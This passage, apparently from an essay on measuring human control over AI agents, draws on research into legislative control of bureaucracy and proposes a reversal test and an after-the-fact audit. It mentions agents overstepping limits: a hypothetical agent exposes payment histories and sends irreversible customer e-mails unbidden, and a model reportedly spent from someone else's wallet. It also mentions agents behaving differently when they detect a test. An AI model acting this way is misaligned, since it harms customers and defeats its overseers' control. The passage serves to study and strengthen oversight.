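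Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, had already tested this on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, which the states run under federal guidelines. They counted the new words that 48 states added to their Medicaid laws in 1995 and 1996. The totals ranged from 216 in South Dakota to 277,496 in California. Two bills on managed care show why they trusted the count. Alaska used just over 600 words to tell its health department to set up at least two pilot projects, and left most of the design to the department. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 and specified who should enrol, who could be refused, where clinics should be and how to notify patients.

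The counts varied much as the theory predicted. Legislatures wrote more when the governor came from the other party, when both chambers opposed the governor, and when members earned enough to treat lawmaking as a career. For states outside the South, the estimates imply that a united opposition legislature paying its members $30,000 a year added about 43,000 more words than a legislature of the governor's own party. If the opposition legislature could also veto the agency's rules, the difference fell to about 17,000 words.

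The result about vetoes is evidence against treating a law's length as a measure of control. A legislature with a veto writes shorter laws because it has another way to restrain the agency, so its control may be just as strong. Huber and colleagues accurately describe their variable as a measure of "efforts" to limit discretion, since they had no data on what the agencies did with their instructions.

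Vakilifathi (2018), in *What is the Effect of Statutory Discretion on Agency Loss?*, points out that prominent studies had assumed, without testing it, that less discretion means less agency loss (the gap between what a legislature wants and what an agency does). Her own test on US states supports the assumption. So detailed laws probably do bind agencies more tightly on average, which counts in favour of specifying. But the longer of two laws doesn't necessarily bind more tightly.

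### What the word count missed

*Signals from the Hill* (Lauterbach, 2021) imagines two bills on sexual assault in the military, each 1,000 words long. One creates an advisory group, describes its structure and orders a study. The other sets up procedures for reporting and judging complaints, fixes punishments, and requires regular figures on prosecutions. A word count gives both bills the same score. Instead of counting words, Lauterbach searched 13,770 bills for more than 30 policy tools, such as fines, grants, deadlines and reporting duties.

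Huber and Shipan went part of the way towards measuring control directly by separating policy language, which states what an agency must do, from procedural language, which states how it must do it. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) quotes their argument that procedural language constrains less. An official can write a required report or consult the required groups and still choose the policy.

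One of Lauterbach's examples suggests that procedural rules can bind very tightly. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 requires some parts of the United States to help voters in languages other than English, and local authorities have applied that rule unevenly. Until a Supreme Court decision in 2013, the Act also required some places to get the Justice Department's approval before changing their election laws, and they almost always complied. The instruction "Ask me before you delete anything" is also procedural, and it can bind an agent just as tightly if the software blocks every deletion until the manager answers.

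A long text may also accompany a large grant of power. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, define discretion as the authority an agency receives, net of the constraints on it. They measured authority by the money Congress gave each agency in a year, and constraint by the pages of instructions in the accompanying committee reports. Agencies with 1 per cent more money had about 0.4 per cent more pages. At that rate, an agency with twice another's budget would have about a third more pages of instructions but about 50 per cent more money per page, and so more discretion by their measure. Similarly, a manager who lets an agent into her company's e-mail, payroll and customer database will probably write more than one who gives it a single spreadsheet, and may still have less control.

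Vannoni and colleagues object that a word count includes boilerplate as well as binding provisions. They wrote a program that uses grammar to find statements that require, forbid or permit something, and ran it on a century of state laws. After a state introduced a merit system, which made officials more independent and harder to fire, its laws contained about 15 per cent more of these provisions. They favour the explanation that legislators who could no longer punish officials afterwards tried harder to bind them beforehand, which would make the extra text a response to lost control.

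Counting provisions also has problems. Vannoni and colleagues compared their program's counts with those of people who had read the same European laws. The program's counts explained 44 per cent of the variation in the human counts of delegated powers, but only 6 per cent for constraints. The researchers suspect that people's judgements of what qualifies as a constraint are too subjective.

The effect of a text also depends on who reads it. Randazzo, Waterman and Fix found in *State Supreme Courts and the Effects of Statutory Constraint* that longer statutes limited the discretion of liberal judges but made it easier for conservative judges to vote according to their ideology. Smith and Yackee write in *A New Measure of U.S. Public Agency Policy Discretion* that agency leaders act on a subjective understanding of how much discretion they have. The same instructions could likewise constrain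 one model and leave another with wide discretion.

Comparing lengths makes even less sense when the tasks differ. Huber and Shipan could use Medicaid to compare states because every state had to deal with it. They found no issue that all 19 parliamentary democracies in their study had to address at the same time, so *Deliberate Discretion?* had to adjust for differences between issues in another way. A company that ranks its employees by prompt length has no such adjustment.

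### Control without visible oversight

Strong control can also leave little to observe. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran question the view that American agencies must be running themselves if Congress seldom investigates or punishes them. An agency that expects to be punished for displeasing Congress may avoid doing so, which leaves Congress no reason to act. An observer would therefore see few punishments whether control was strong or absent.

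Their case is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. It pursued an ambitious programme in the 1970s until Congress turned on it in hearings at the end of the decade. Weingast and Moran argue that the commission had been following its overseers' wishes before the hearings, and that the hearings reflected a change in those wishes. By then, members who favoured an active commission had been replaced on the Senate subcommittee overseeing it by members who did not. Many people instead saw the hearings as Congress reining in a runaway agency. Measuring the amount of oversight could not have shown which explanation was right, so Weingast and Moran had to look at whether the agency's behaviour varied with what its overseers wanted.

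In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguish two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators sensibly prefer the fire alarm, because it takes less of their time and directs their attention to violations that someone objects to. Critics who counted only police patrols had concluded that Congress neglected oversight.

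The office manager could also rely on alarms, but these cover only the mistakes that someone notices and wants to report. A customer who receives somebody else's order history will complain. But a former employee who can still open the payment histories has no reason to report it, and the customers whose privacy is at risk don't know about it. Lauterbach notes that legislators can write the triggers for alarms into the law. Similarly, the manager's specification can tell the agent to send each salesperson a list of changes to their own customers.

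Legislatures and agencies differ from principals and AI agents in ways that limit the comparison. Officials have careers and budgets to protect, so they have reason to anticipate what Congress would punish, whereas an agent faces no penalty for displeasing the manager. Legislatures write long laws largely because they distrust an agency's aims, but the people in the study by Petridis and colleagues wrote more for an AI because they expected it to misunderstand what they wanted. A legislature also cannot rerun the same decade under a different law and compare the results, while the manager can copy her database and run the same agent 20 times in a day. She can change her instructions whenever she likes, but Weingast and Moran had to wait for elections to change what the overseers wanted.

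### What a final decision contributes

A company might try to secure control by having a person take every final decision. Suppose the agent recommends whether to archive or keep each of 1,000 inactive customers, and the manager then decides every case herself. In *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer offer a way to calculate how much she contributes. Their measure, known as ResQu, gives the human's share of responsibility for an outcome Z as

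Resp(Z) = H(Z | A) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, meaning its uncertainty in bits. A is everything the automated system did, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The ratio is 0 if the system's behaviour fully predicts the outcome and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose the agent recommends archiving half the customers. If the manager overrules 5 per cent of its recommendations, equally often in each direction, the outcomes still divide evenly, so H(Z) is one bit per customer. Someone who knows the agent's recommendation can predict her decision with 95 per cent accuracy, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so her share is 0.29. If she overrules 1 per cent, her share falls to 0.08, and if she approves everything, it is zero, although she makes all 1,000 decisions in each case. Douer and Meyer apply their model to autonomous weapons and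 conclude that a person's share is often low even when they have major functions in the system, and that a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" can therefore be misleading.

The ratio is a better measure of who contributed to the last step than of who controlled the result. A manager who ignored the agent and tossed a coin for each customer would score 1. A manager who wrote a careful archiving rule, and approved every recommendation because the agent had applied the rule correctly, would score 0, even though a different rule would have led to a different list. To credit her for what she achieves through her instructions, the analyst has to vary them. The model also assumes that the person and the system behave in stable ways that the analyst knows.

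### A reversal test

A reversal test would measure control directly, though it is a proposal and not an established method. The manager changes one preference in the specification, keeps everything else the same, and runs the agent several times on a copy of the data. She then compares the results with those from an equal number of runs with the original specification. The difference in success rate between the two sets of runs is the influence of the instruction.

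Suppose she wants only the accountant to see payment histories, but her specification doesn't say so. The agent restricts access in 2 of 10 runs without that instruction and in 9 of 10 with it, so the instruction has an influence of 0.7. The agent follows a rule about date format in 10 of 10 runs when she states it and in 9 of 10 when she doesn't, so that rule has an influence of 0.1. Multiplying these by stakes of 50 and 1 gives 35 and 0.1. The results estimate two terms in the earlier stake-weighted sum, and they don't depend on the length of either instruction.

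Influence measures how much an instruction changes what the agent does by default. The manager also has to ask for the opposite to find out whether she controls a choice at all. The invented results below include a third choice.

| Number of runs out of 10 in which | She asks for it | She says nothing | She asks for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the accountant can see payment histories | 9 | 2 | 1 |
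| Dates have the day before the month | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| The old database survives | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The date instruction adds little, but the manager has full control over the format, because the agent switches it whenever she asks. She could delete the instruction and still change the format later. The old database survives whatever she writes. If that is because she gave the agent a read-only account, she controls the outcome through the account settings, and the result should reassure her. If she doesn't know why it survives, she has been getting what she wants from a default she can't change, which will matter if she ever needs to delete the database.

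The manager should judge each run by the state of the new system, not by the agent's summary. She needs the unchanged runs even if she remembers how the agent behaved last week. Vafa and colleagues could tell how much of people's improvement came from skill only because they compared it with blind rewrites. The manager can run a similar check by rewording an irrelevant sentence in a few runs. If access to payment histories changes as much after that edit as after her instruction, she has measured the agent's sensitivity to wording in general.

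Her control also depends on whether she can change her mind during the work, which she could test by reversing some instructions partway through. After the agent has transferred half the records, she tells it to keep inactive customers instead of archiving them. She then counts how many inactive customers it keeps in the remaining records and how many it restores from the earlier ones, since an agent might keep all the later ones without restoring any it had already archived.

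#### What the test costs and where it fails

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. A standard 95 per cent interval for the influence of the instruction about payment histories runs from about 0.27 to 0.86, so with a stake of 50 its weighted value could be from 13 to 43. The interval for the date rule includes zero. The manager can therefore conclude that the instruction about payment histories probably has some effect, but not whether it is better than another with an influence of 0.6.

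Testing all 20 choices this way would take 210 runs: 10 for each choice, plus 10 shared runs with nothing changed. Testing only the two consequential choices would take 30. Since a choice with a stake of 1 contributes at most 1 point, she loses little by leaving the other 18 untested. She can also vary several preferences at once. Testing five preferences separately would take 60 runs, but if each run states a different mix of the five, 20 runs can give her 10 with each preference and 10 without it. This works only if the instructions don't interfere with one another, which they sometimes do.

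Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, ask whether such a test measures what it claims to measure, whether it covers all of it, and whether the findings hold in the real world. They reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception in AI systems, and none rated highly on the third question. The reversal test's findings may not hold in the real world either. A copy of the database may not behave like the live one, the agent may act differently if it detects that it is in a trial, and a pass may mean little after the model changes. The test also covers only the preferences that the manager thought to vary.

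The reversal test is a more valid measure of control because it records behaviour and doesn't rely on how much in control anyone feels. Uuk and colleagues likewise found that tests of a model's behaviour gave more robust evidence than tests of its self-knowledge.

### An audit for work that cannot be rerun

Some work happens only once. The manager can't send 3,000 e-mails ten times to see what the agent would do, and a negotiation with a supplier has no copy. Here she can carry out an audit, which is also a proposal. After the work, she lists the consequential choices in it. For each she records who made it, whether she had foreseen it, whether she noticed the outcome in time, and whether she could have reversed it. An audit of the transfer might look like this, with the date format included for comparison:

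| Choice | Stake | Who settled it | Foreseen? | Noticed in time? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the old database | 50 | Manager, in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to payment histories | 50 | Agent, by default | No | No | Partly |
| E-mailing 200 customers to confirm their numbers | 20 | Agent, by default | No | No | No |
| Which of two phone numbers to keep | 10 | Agent, from company policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
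| Date format | 1 | Manager, in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent settled three of the five choices, but the manager still had control over one of them, the choice about phone numbers. She knew that some customers had two, left the choice to the agent, looked at the results and could have changed them. She had not foreseen the other two choices, about access and the e-mails, and by the time she found out, employees had read the payment histories and customers had received the messages. Those two choices carry 70 of the 131 points at stake.

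The answers also suggest what to fix. Chin and colleagues list ways a control loop can fail, including indicators that lag behind events and interventions that come at the wrong time. If the manager didn't notice a choice, she needs better or earlier reports. If she noticed it but couldn't reverse it, she needs a backup, or a delay before the agent's action takes effect. Adding a sentence to the specification would have helped with access, and perhaps with the e-mails, but the table shows no need to write more about dates.

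People tend to believe afterwards that they saw things coming, so before the agent starts, the manager should write down the choices she expects. She should also use system logs to list what happened where she can. For instance, an audit based on the OpenAI research model's final report would have missed that the model spent from someone else's wallet. Even a perfect log records only one run, so the reversal test is better wherever she can use it.

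#### When people disagree about what matters

Both methods depend on stakes, and people in the same company will disagree about them. Suppose the instruction about payment histories has an influence of 0.7 and a rule for merging duplicates has an influence of 0.2. The accountant puts their stakes at 50 and 5, and the head of sales puts them at 5 and 60. The two instructions add 36 out of a possible 55 points under the accountant's stakes, and 15.5 out of a possible 65 under the head of sales's.

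Averaging the two would hide how much better the specification serves the accountant. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to the person or group who has it, so it makes sense to give each person a separate figure. The influences come from the same runs whoever supplies the stakes, so the two people can disagree about what matters without disagreeing about what the agent did. Often they won't need to settle the disagreement. Here, both would agree that the date format matters little and that the merging rule needs work.

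#### Choices that nobody lists

A choice that is missing from the list gets no score, and this is harder to fix than a disagreement. The manager can search for missing choices by comparing the company's systems, including files, permissions and sent mail, before and after the work, without deciding in advance where to look. She can also ask the people who use the results. A salesperson may know that one customer's two addresses are separate branches, which nobody in the office would have thought to write down.

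Two people working separately can estimate how many choices they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the manager lists 12 consequential choices, the accountant lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The accountant found 8 of the manager's 12, or two-thirds. If her 10 choices are also two-thirds of all the consequential choices, there are 15 in total. The two lists contain 14 different choices, so about one is missing. If only 4 had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 30, and 12 would be missing.

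This estimate assumes that each person's chance of finding a choice doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But both will tend to find the obvious choices and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate is probably too low. A customer or an outside database specialist would make a better second reader than a colleague who has used the old system for the same ten years.
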